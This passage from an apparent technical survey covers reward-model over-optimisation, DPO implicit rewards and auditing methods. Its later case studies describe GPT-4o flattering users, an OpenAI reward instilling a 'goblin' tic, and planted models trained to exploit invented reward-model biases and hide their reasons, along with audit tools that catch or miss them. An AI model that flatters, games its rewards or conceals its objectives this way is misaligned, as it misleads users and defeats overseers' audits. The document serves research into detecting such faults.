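Here α describes the early gains and β how quickly over-optimisation reduces them. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, choosing the best of 16 answers gains 0.99 points, the best of 1,000 gains 1.25, and the best of 60,000 gains only 1.16, even though the proxy's score would have risen throughout.

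In this example, best-of-16 stops well before the peak. That may be one reason benchmark scores predict best-of-16 results so much better than PPO results, since PPO can change a policy far more.

Larger proxy reward models and more preference data gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A KL penalty didn't raise the gold score a policy could reach at a given distance from where it started. It acted like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings. The experiments also can't measure any difference between the gold model and what people want.

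Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the greatest possible gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the optimisation may use. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings no more real improvement and risks doing damage. More data raises the limit very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the square root of log M by only 40 percent.

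They tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion, choosing among as many as 8,192 answers. The best gold score rose with M about as predicted. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted the results about as well as the square root of log M, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The experiments used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers, and they suggest training a policy as a next step.

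Raychev and colleagues did train policies, and their results show that generative reward models have the same weakness. One policy trained with a reasoning judge rose to a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501. By then, a policy whose judge was the same base model with no judge training had reached 542. Someone who followed only the training judge's verdicts could easily have missed the decline.

### Choosing a separate grader

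A developer who wants to track a policy's progress therefore needs a grader that took no part in its training. Using a different model may not be enough, because two graders can make the same mistakes. In Gehrmann's summary experiment, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89 percent of the time, while the human annotators agreed only 73 percent. Two such judges may be relying on the same features of the text, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than it appears.

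The gold judge in the Reddit experiments was even more closely connected to the small judges, because it had labelled their training data and came from the same model family. It agreed with readers' votes on 79 percent of held-out stories, but people had written those stories, and the policies soon wrote quite differently. In one of the best-rated sets of stories, 94 percent began with the same line. The gold judge compared only two stories at a time, so it couldn't penalise this repetition, which anyone reading a dozen of the stories would notice.

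Lambert wrote in 2024 that, from what he had heard, companies mostly check their reward models by measuring agreement with human judgements on similar material. If a grader is meant to track a policy during training, that material has to include the policy's latest answers, so people have to judge new samples as the policy changes.

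## Experiments on the implicit rewards of models trained without a reward model

The graders compared so far were built or prompted to grade. DPO trains a policy without producing a separate grader, but anyone with both the policy and the reference model can compute an answer's implicit reward. This reward is β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for the answer to the reference model's. It can be computed only if the developer kept a copy of the reference model.

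A developer who wants to grade answers needs an implicit reward that agrees with people's judgments. An auditor who wants to know what DPO changed in the policy can use the log ratio even if it ranks answers badly, because it measures that change by definition. If the policy has learned a foolish preference, the implicit reward should reflect it.

### If the reference model is missing

Without the reference model, the only score for an answer is the probability the policy gives it, which is a poor substitute mainly because it falls with length. If a policy gives each token a probability of about one half, every token lowers the log-probability by about 0.69, so an answer of 50 tokens scores about 35 higher than one of 100 tokens. With β = 0.1, a strong preference of 2 points corresponds to a difference in log ratios of only 20, which the difference in length would hide. The reference model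 also gives long answers low probabilities, so dividing by its probability removes most of the effect.

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the preprint that introduced RewardBench, included DPO models only when their reference model was available. Razin and colleagues tested an implicit reward without the reference term on one Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and it generalised much like the standard version. But they also left the term out during training, so training could compensate for its absence. Their result therefore doesn't show that an auditor can ignore the reference model after ordinary DPO training.

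### DPO models as graders

The first version of RewardBench compared many DPO models with explicit reward models. Besides its own test pairs, it used four older test sets of preference labels. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Type of reward | Overall | Difficult chat | Older test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (Llama 3 8B) | Explicit | 89.0 | 76.8 | 74.3 |
| Starling 34B | Explicit | 81.4 | 57.2 | 71.4 |
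| Tulu 2 70B | Implicit (DPO) | 76.1 | 60.5 | 52.8 |
| Zephyr 7B alpha | Implicit (DPO) | 73.4 | 62.5 | 53.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B Chat | Implicit (DPO) | 69.8 | 70.2 | 41.2 |

On the older test sets, the Tulu and Zephyr models did barely better than chance, and the Qwen model did worse than chance. Yet all three beat Starling on difficult chat, which includes trick questions where a well-written answer responds to the wrong prompt. The models differed in base model and training data, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from DPO. Some explicit reward models were also trained on data from the older test sets, although Starling wasn't.

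Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* by training explicit and implicit reward models on the same preference pairs, starting from the same three chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the training dataset, neither type had an advantage, with the explicit model more accurate in 52 percent of the comparisons. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90 percent of the comparisons, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3 percent lower on average and 7 percent lower at worst.

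A small loss of accuracy can still matter if a developer uses the scores for more training. In iterative DPO, the policy writes new answers, a reward model picks the better ones, and DPO continues on the resulting pairs. Lin and colleagues did this with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to GPT-4's, after correcting for length. Ordinary DPO had raised this rate from 5.9 to 10.1 percent. Two more rounds raised it to 13.9 percent when an explicit reward model chose the answers, and to 11.1 percent when the policy's own implicit reward was used, which is about a quarter of the gain.

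### The same data and loss, with different scores

Razin and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from each of six chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same Bradley–Terry loss for both types. One set of models was trained on 2,000 preference pairs about general chat, and another on 1,000 pairs of correct and incorrect maths solutions. Training continued until both types ranked more than 99 percent of the training pairs correctly.

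The researchers then tested the models on new pairs, including chat answers that GPT-4.1 had translated or reworded with as little overlap as possible. They checked 40 of the reworded answers by hand and found that 39 kept their meaning. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the six base models:

| Test pairs | Chat-trained, explicit | Chat-trained, implicit | Maths-trained, explicit | Maths-trained, implicit |
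|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| Chat, reworded | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| Chat, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| Chat, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths (RewardBench) | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on chat, the explicit models were about 11 points more accurate than the implicit models on new chat pairs. Lin and colleagues found no such gap on familiar kinds of data. One possible reason for the difference is that Razin and colleagues trained for five passes through a small dataset, while Lin and colleagues trained their implicit models for only two passes. Repeating a small dataset that many times may have encouraged the implicit models to memorise particular words.

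The largest gap is on the RewardBench maths pairs after training on maths, where the explicit models were almost perfect and the implicit ones were at chance. These pairs probably test more than mathematical judgement. RewardBench pairs reference solutions with incorrect ones written by language models, so the explicit models may have learned to recognise the style of a reference solution. The implicit models did better on these pairs after training on chat (73.7 percent) than after training on maths (51.5 percent), which also suggests that something other than mathematical knowledge affected the scores.

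### Why wording matters more to an implicit reward

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards depend more on the particular words in an answer than the scores of trained reward models do. Their argument is easiest to follow in the case where training changes only the output layer and leaves the internal states fixed.

In an explicit reward model, the output layer is the reward direction w. One training step on a preference pair moves w towards the internal state of the chosen answer and away from that of the rejected one. The score of any other answer z then changes by

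$$\Delta r(z) = c\; h_z\cdot\big(h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

where h is the internal state at the end of each answer and c is a positive number. If the chosen answer is "yes" and the rejected one is "no", the score of "certainly" will probably rise too, because its internal state resembles that of "yes". The model has never needed to see the word "certainly" in training.

In an implicit reward model, the output layer has a separate weight vector u for every token in the vocabulary. Training on "yes" and "no" changes only the vectors for those two tokens. For two other one-token answers, a and b, the difference between the implicit rewards is

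$$r(a) - r(b) = \beta\,\big[(u_a - u_a^{0}) - (u_b - u_b^{0})\big]\cdot h_x$$

where u⁰ is the vector before training and h_x is the internal state at the end of the prompt. Neither vector has changed, so the difference is zero. The model can't rank "certainly" above "nope", however similar they are to the words it has learned. Razin and colleagues prove that its accuracy on unseen tokens stays at exactly 50 percent in this setting.

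With longer answers, training can even wrongly lower the reward of an answer that means the same as the chosen one. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so making "yes" more likely in some context takes probability away from "certainly" in similar contexts.

They tested this with statements that a model could agree or disagree with. The chosen answers agreed ("A truthful reply is yes") and the rejected ones disagreed ("My judgement: no"). This time, they trained all the weights. Both types of model ranked the original answers perfectly. On reworded answers, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2 percent of the time.

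The opening word of the reworded answers may have made that figure unusually low. Both reworded versions of agreement began "My response would be", and half the rejected answers in training began with "My". An implicit reward model that had learned to make "My" less likely as an opening word would give a lower reward to the reworded agreement. This fits the theory, since the opening word is a superficial cue, but other rewordings might have produced an accuracy closer to 50 percent.

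The chat results support the theory less clearly than the researchers suggest. The implicit models did worse than the explicit ones on every version of the chat pairs, but rewording lowered accuracy about equally, by 6.5 points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit ones. Translation into French lowered it by 10.7 points for the explicit models and 3.0 for the implicit ones. Razin and colleagues argue that even new chat pairs test sensitivity to wording, because they resemble the training pairs in meaning but differ in wording. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test with these data.

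Anyone who inspects a DPO model should still take the warning seriously. If one flattering answer has a higher implicit reward than one blunt answer, the difference may come from a few words and have little to do with flattery. Scoring several differently worded versions of each answer would help separate the effect of flattery from the effect of wording.

### Rival explanations for the gap

Other researchers had suggested that implicit reward models perform poorly because DPO trains the same network to recognise good answers and to write them. Writing good answers is often harder than recognising them.

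Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones without being able to generate correct ones. The policy can score every correct answer at least δ points above every incorrect one while raising the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). For example, if the reference model generates a correct answer once in a billion attempts and δ equals β, the policy can rank all answers correctly while still generating a correct one less than three times in a billion.

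They confirmed this with the puzzle of finding a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. They trained reward models from Pythia-1B, a small open language model, on 1,000 graphs with 10 points each. On new graphs, the implicit models picked the valid route 99.3 percent of the time and the explicit ones 98.0 percent. When asked to write a route for each graph, the implicit models never produced a valid one. So a model can learn to judge answers without learning to write them, although this doesn't prove that learning to write never interferes with judging ordinary chat.

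The gap may also arise because an explicit model uses only the internal state at the end of the answer, while an implicit reward also depends on the states at earlier tokens, when the answer's meaning may still be unclear. To test this, the researchers trained an explicit model on the average of all the internal states in the answer, and it behaved much like the standard explicit model. Leaving out the reference term, as described above, didn't remove the gap either. They ran both checks on only one base model.

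A further comparison fits their explanation well. They trained generative reward models, which read a question and an answer and score the answer by the probability of "Yes", meaning that it is correct. This score is also a token probability, but the token is always the same, so the score can't reward or penalise the answer's words directly. After training on chat, these models were right on 71.4 percent of new chat pairs and 66.7 percent of reworded ones, close to the explicit models.

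### Where implicit rewards do as well or better

An implicit reward may be the better choice for some purposes. After training on chat, the implicit models beat the explicit ones by 22 points on the RewardBench maths pairs and by about 8 points on code. After training on maths, they led by nearly 14 points on code. Lin and colleagues didn't focus on maths or code, which may be why they found the explicit models ahead on almost every unfamiliar dataset.

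Razin and colleagues leave the reason for future work. For code, the form of the test may be part of the reason. Many RewardBench code pairs differ only in the one or two tokens that introduce a bug. An implicit reward adds up a score for every token, so a change at the faulty token directly changes the total. An explicit reward model has to carry the effect of that token through to its final internal state. If this is the explanation, the advantage would be useful for finding small errors but wouldn't extend to comparing two differently written programs.

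A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so that a developer can see where the reasoning went wrong. Implicit rewards are also convenient for this, because adding up the token rewards in each step gives a score without extra training. But like a single token's reward, a step's score includes any change in the prospects of the rest of the answer, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the step contains a mistake. Razin and colleagues tested only complete answers, so their results don't show whether sensitivity to wording makes these step scores less reliable.

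Implicit rewards also have the advantage that a developer who has used DPO gets the score without training anything else. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, this score still improved the policy a little, so it may be good enough for a rough first selection of answers. Explicit rewards also separate answers more widely, which gives a reinforcement learning algorithm a clearer signal. On new chat pairs, the average gap between two answers was 1.01 standard deviations of the score for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit ones.

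### Finding the answers that changed most

The experiments above all score existing answers. An auditor could also search for the answers whose probability changed most, similar to exhaustive token search with an explicit reward model. This search would take much less computation. An explicit reward model needs a separate pass for each one-token answer, but a language model gives the probability of every possible first token in a single pass, so scoring the whole vocabulary takes only one pass through each of the two models being compared.

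Christian and colleagues tried this in a 2026 study and got poor results from the raw log ratio. Both models assign almost no probability to most tokens in the vocabulary, and the large but meaningless ratios of such tokens fill both ends of the ranking.

To prevent this, they multiply the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

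Here p and q are the token's probabilities under the first and second models. Suppose the probability of a piece of computer code rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, while that of "freedom" rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The raw log ratios are 6.9 and 1.4, so the code ranks first. With the weighting, the code scores about 0.000000003 and "freedom" scores 0.35.

They tested the formula on a change they had made themselves. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer "greatest thing ever" questions with one of ten words about authority, including "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". They trained it on 360 question-and-answer pairs, repeating the full set 50 times. The model then answered each of nine new questions with one of the ten words. The researchers compared the original and altered models using eight scores, to see which scores ranked the ten words highest.

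Four of the scores, including the weighted one, recovered all ten words when the test used the same chat format as the training. When the format differed, the weighted score tied for best with a version that multiplies the log ratio by q alone. The appendix reports this tie, although the main text says that the weighted score outperformed all the others. The researchers preferred the average of p and q because it treats the two models alike, so swapping them only reverses the ranking.

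This was an easy test because such heavy training concentrates nearly all the probability on a few words, and a score that favours probable words will rank those words highly. DPO usually makes smaller changes, spread over long answers. The altered model was also trained by supervised fine-tuning on example answers, without preference pairs.

The weighting also makes the score favor changes that most affect what a model usually says, so it can miss rare changes that matter. If DPO raised the probability of a dangerous answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the weighted score would be only about 0.0002. An auditor looking for rare failures should score suspicious answers individually with the unweighted log ratio.

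### "Freedom" and "Love" in 21 pairs of models

Christian and colleagues then compared the Gemma 2 chat models with the Llama 3 chat models. Among the 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score for the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, at 0.50. "Love" had the second-lowest score, at −0.39. The pair of asterisks that starts bold text had the lowest, at −0.51, which reflects a formatting habit.

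They repeated the comparison for all 21 pairs of three Gemma models and seven Llama models. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in every pair, and "Love" was always one of the two lowest-scoring tokens. This matches the difference they had found between explicit reward models built on the two families, so a researcher can detect the difference without training a reward model. The 21 results are not fully independent, because models in the same family come from the same developer and probably share much of their training.

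The gap between the two words mostly grew with model size. Christian and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect is robust and increasing, but the score can also grow if a model becomes more certain. Suppose Llama gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.5. If Gemma gives it 0.1, the score is 0.48. If a larger Gemma is more confident in "Love" and gives "Freedom" only 0.001, the score rises to 1.56. A larger model may give the same answer more consistently without having a stronger preference in longer conversations.

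Some high-scoring tokens are also hard to interpret because they are only the start of an answer. "Friend", one of the top Llama tokens, could lead to "Friendship", which belongs with "Love", and "Har" could lead to "Harmony". Llama and Gemma divide words into tokens differently, so a fragment may score highly because a word is two tokens in one model and one in the other. A DPO model and its reference model normally share a vocabulary, which would remove this problem.

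The log ratio between a DPO model and its own reference model would isolate the effect of preference training, which is closer to what an auditor wants to know about a DPO model. Neither Llama nor Gemma is the reference model for the other, so their log ratio combines every difference in data and training. Christian and colleagues didn't compare a DPO model with its reference, but doing so requires only the two sets of weights.

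### Looking for preferences inside the policy

A log ratio measures a change in the policy's output. Some researchers have instead looked for traces of preference training in the policy's internal states, an early example being *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023). They usually use a probe, a small model that predicts something from another network's activations, such as whether people would prefer an answer. A successful probe shows that the policy contains this information, but the policy may have had it before preference training, so it is essential to run the same probe on the reference model.

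Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, asked which layers preference training affects. He compared Meta's Llama 3.2 1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 preference pairs from Anthropic, measuring how much more likely each model made the chosen answer than the rejected one. He then copied the tuned model's activations into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how this difference changed.

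The middle layers had the largest effect. Chaudhury also ran a regression to find which layers' activation changes predicted the effect, and only layer 8 of the 16 had a nonzero coefficient. He concludes that preference tuning works through a narrow set of middle layers.

The evidence for this is weak. The coefficient for layer 8 is −0.18, so a larger movement in that layer predicted a smaller effect, which is odd if the layer is responsible for the improvement. LASSO, the regression method, also tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and set the others to zero. Activations in neighbouring layers usually change together, so LASSO keeping only one layer doesn't mean that the others are unimportant.

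The study is also unclear about how the tuned model was trained. One figure labels it a DPO model, but the description of the method refers to supervised fine-tuning. Much of the difference between the two models may come from learning to answer as a chat assistant. It would be better to compare a DPO model with its immediate reference model. Even then, finding the right layer would show only where the network changed, and other methods would be needed to find out which preferences it had learned.

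### Training a reward model as a diagnostic

If the preference data are available, researchers can train an explicit reward model on the pairs the developer used for DPO. They could then apply all the methods from earlier sections to it, including exhaustive token search, feature analysis and tests with altered answers. They would use this model only to learn which preferences a network can pick up from the data, not to train a policy.

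Reward models inherit preferences from their base models, so a diagnostic model built on Llama could misrepresent a DPO model built on Gemma. The best base for the diagnostic model is the DPO model's own reference model. Training a second diagnostic model on a different base would also help. A preference that appears in both models is more likely to come from the preference data, while a preference that appears in only one may come from pretraining.

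Researchers could also change the data. Suppose the diagnostic model and the DPO model's implicit reward both prefer answers with headings. Retraining the diagnostic model without the pairs in which only the chosen answer has headings would show whether those pairs caused its preference. To test this for the policy, the researchers would have to repeat DPO on the reduced data.

Examining a diagnostic model can't replace examining the DPO model, because the two may learn different things from the same pairs. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the explicit models were right on 75.2 percent of new chat pairs and the implicit ones on 64.6 percent, so the two must have disagreed on at least 10.6 percent. After training on chat, they disagreed on at least 22 percent of the RewardBench maths pairs. The true figures are probably higher, since the models need not make the same mistakes.

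If the diagnostic model scores polite answers higher however they are worded, but the implicit reward does so only for some wordings, DPO probably taught the policy certain polite phrases and little about politeness in general. If both score polite answers higher regardless of wording, the preference likely comes from the data. The researchers could then sample answers from the policy and the reference model to see whether the policy really is more polite, since the implicit reward may differ between answers that neither model would write.

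This requires the developer's actual preference pairs. For iterative DPO, these include the pairs from every later round, which depend on the policy's answers at the time and on the grader that labelled them. A reward model trained only on the original dataset would miss any preference introduced in those later rounds.

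## Cases: tracing a language model's behaviour to its rewards

OpenAI has twice published an explanation of how its rewards changed the way ChatGPT writes. These faults arose by accident in a widely used product, but nobody outside the company can check the explanations. Anthropic instead asked teams of researchers to find a fault it had built into a model, so the fault is certain but artificial.

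### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI staff started looking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after the launch and "gremlin" by 52 percent, but the company didn't find this especially alarming.

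Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated in one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could pick. Each personality put standing instructions (a system prompt) before the conversation. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin", so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as any other response. Its system prompt asked for "playful use of language", which could explain some of the difference without any fault in the rewards.

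To look for a fault, OpenAI had its coding agent, Codex, go through answers the model had written during reinforcement learning and compare those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to answers with these words in 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit.

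The 76.2 percent is the share of datasets, not the share of comparisons that the goblin answer won. OpenAI hasn't published the number of datasets (at least 21, given the percentage) or the size of the uplift in each. The size of the uplift matters because the formula for the optimal policy is exponential in the reward. If the penalty weight β were 0.1, an advantage of only 0.1 points would multiply the odds of a goblin by about 2.7, roughly the increase that staff measured in November. OpenAI hasn't said whether it used such a penalty.

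Comparing answers to the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks both elicit goblins and earn high scores. But an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. OpenAI writes at one point that it unknowingly gave particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures. Elsewhere it describes a process in which playful style earns the reward and some of the playful answers happen to contain the tic. A counterfactual pair, with "goblin" in one version and a duller word in the other, would distinguish these two faults, but OpenAI doesn't report testing one.

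It also doesn't say whether the "reward signal" came from a reward model with a scoring layer, a judge model with written instructions, or something else. The goblin case is therefore good evidence that developers should query their rewards, but it may not involve a faulty reward model in the sense used here.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI gave this reward only in training with the Nerdy prompt, but ChatGPT also mentioned goblins without the prompt. The company therefore tracked how often the model mentioned goblins with and without the prompt as training progressed, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt rose from 1 in 100 answers to 4 in 100, the rate without it might have risen from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. The second increase is tiny in absolute terms, but it applies to nearly all of ChatGPT's traffic.

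OpenAI also describes a second route, through supervised fine-tuning. Developers often reuse answers from reinforcement learning as fine-tuning examples, so a tic that once earned a reward can enter the next round of training as ordinary text. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 turned up many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. This makes tracing harder, since a model can pick up a habit from such data even if none of its own rewards favours it.

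OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. That fall doesn't test the effect of the reward, because removing a prompt doesn't retrain the model. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality and still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI used the model's instructions in Codex to tell it not to talk about goblins.

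OpenAI has since removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the data, but it hasn't published results from a model trained after these changes. Even if such a model rarely mentioned goblins, that wouldn't show which change was responsible. To find out, OpenAI would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the reward. The published evidence therefore consists of an association between one reward and the words, parallel growth under two prompts, and a mechanism that explains both. I would be surprised if the explanation were wrong, but outsiders don't have the answers or scores they would need to check it.

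Outsiders can run experiments to see how far a habit spreads between prompts, though these can't show what happened inside OpenAI. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), for example, includes its own goblin experiment, with tests under several system prompts, among them an empty one and one that forbids mentioning creatures.

### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

In the earlier case, no single reward was obviously at fault. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions.

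OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The relative weights of these rewards affect how the model behaves. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

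Some invented scores show how this can happen without a change in either reward:

| Answer | Primary reward | User feedback | Total at 90% / 10% | Total at 60% / 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 2 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Flattering | 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Training favours the candid answer under the first set of weights and the flattering one under the second. An auditor who queried only the primary reward would get the same scores before and after the update and find nothing wrong. The auditor would have to score answers with the full weighted sum to catch the fault.

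OpenAI's explanation is plausible and matches a more general one in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). The survey describes how a reward model can learn from its data to score agreement highly, so that the policy learns to agree because doing so reliably earns reward. It also cites evidence that sycophancy increases during RLHF. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that the changes "may have played a part". It doesn't say how it converted clicks into a reward, or what the primary reward was.

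It isn't clear how new the thumbs data were. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals as a regular part of how it teaches its models. In its later account, OpenAI called the reward an addition. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee whose reaction appears in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood this to be the first time OpenAI had used such a reward, and thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

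OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts before release, generally looked good. None of the tests it used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, so it had the same weakness as the new reward. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a model that flatters will do well. The only warning came from some expert testers, who said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

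The evidence again lacks a comparison between models trained with and without the suspect reward. OpenAI may well have had suitable models, since it says it often tests adjustments separately before combining them, but it published no such comparison.

### A model with a planted fault

Anthropic's researchers avoided this uncertainty in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by creating the fault themselves. They trained a model on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is unsuitable, and lower scores to answers that tell people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on the biases and to hide its reason for doing so. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model. Kocher, West and colleagues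 (2026) point out in *Diff Mining* that not all of the teams succeeded, even after tens of hours of work.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, giving outsiders a public version to study. They trained the model on the invented documents first, then used DPO. For each prompt, they sampled six answers and had a language model count the biases that were both relevant and present in each one. They used this count as the reward and paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest. A final round of DPO taught the model not to reveal what it was doing.

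The experiment shows that rewarding a habit can instil it, but not how biases arise in a reward model, because no actual reward model with these 52 biases exists. DPO increased the model's use of the rewarded biases that the researchers tested, and of five others that they had left out of this stage. The model had read about those five but had never been rewarded for them. Ordinary fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers worked less well and made the five less common than before, perhaps because of how the researchers had filtered the data.

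Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the model has adopted pleasing reward models as a goal, but one of their tests gives this only weak support. They included a news article about a new bias in the prompt and checked whether the model acted on the bias more often when the article attributed the preference to a reward model than to, say, a mathematician. In the original Anthropic model, this difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the Llama version, it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

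### Finding the planted fault from outside and inside

Black-box methods use only the text a model produces. The researchers tried two that take the model out of its usual role. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message. In third-person sampling, it continues a passage about an assistant with strange habits. Anthropic's original model revealed information about the biases in 1.2 percent of samples with the first method and 11.4 percent with the second. Both methods also revealed the biases in the Llama version before it was trained to conceal them, but afterwards the rates were close to zero.

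The researchers ran each method 100 times. With a true rate of 1.2 percent, 100 samples would contain no confession about 30 percent of the time, so the result for user persona sampling may not differ from the original. The drop from 11.4 percent is much too large to be due to chance.

These rates count mentions of reward models, but the habits themselves were still easy to see. In one example, the model says that July has 31.0 days. A user would notice that this was odd, as ChatGPT's users noticed the goblins, but wouldn't learn where the habit came from.

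Sheshadri and colleagues looked inside the network with a sparse autoencoder that another group had trained on the original Llama model. One of the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's turn was also active wherever the model applied a bias, whether it was adding a needless decimal, recommending a film or telling the user to vote. The feature also responded to the invented documents. This suggests that the model represents these unrelated habits as having something in common. But the researchers already knew the biases when they picked the feature, and in the original Llama it responds mostly to technical and scientific text. They aren't sure that finding it would have helped an auditor.

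Kocher and colleagues compared the altered model's logits, the numbers a model gives each token before converting them into probabilities, with the original Llama's. Within one context, differences in logits rank tokens in the same order as the log ratio behind an implicit reward. With the suggested settings, the method finds the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 unrelated web texts, then counts how often each token appears among them.

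The top tokens included "chocolate", "decimal", "atomic" and the programming language "Kotlin", and the researchers could link them to at least a third of the 52 biases. For Spanish text, the top tokens included colour words, which match one of the five unrewarded biases. Without the list of biases, it would be harder to infer a belief about reward models from "chocolate", although "AI" was also near the top. The comparison covers training on the invented documents as well as DPO, so a model recently trained on text about chocolate may give the word a higher probability whether or not anyone rewarded it.

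A third approach gets the model to describe itself. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained an add-on for this purpose and asked the Llama version 100 general questions. The model's answers described 16 of the 52 behaviours but never their cause, which was that the model was trying to score well with reward models.

Anthropic has also automated the search. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent investigating the original model found the hidden goal in 13 percent of runs, and in 42 percent when a further step pooled many investigations. Success depended on interpretability tools and a search through the training data. The developers had used the same model while building the agent, which may have inflated these figures.

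Success on this model may not carry over to others. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in 56 models. An agent that could only chat with the models found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, a black-box one that generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58 percent. Sparse autoencoders helped little. Models that learned their behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from example conversations. Anthropic's model and its Llama copy both learned from documents. A habit that developed from ordinary rewards, like the goblins, may leave fewer traces.

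### When a model follows what it believes about the grader

The planted model acts on false beliefs about reward models. If ordinary training produces anything similar, a policy's behaviour could differ from what its reward favours, which would make it harder to trace the behaviour to the reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards a certain coding style and the developer prefers the opposite style. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

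$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where rate_f is how often the model uses style f, G is the grader's preference and D the developer's. If the first copy uses the style 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. Using opposed preferences helps rule out the possibility that the documents merely brought the style to mind.

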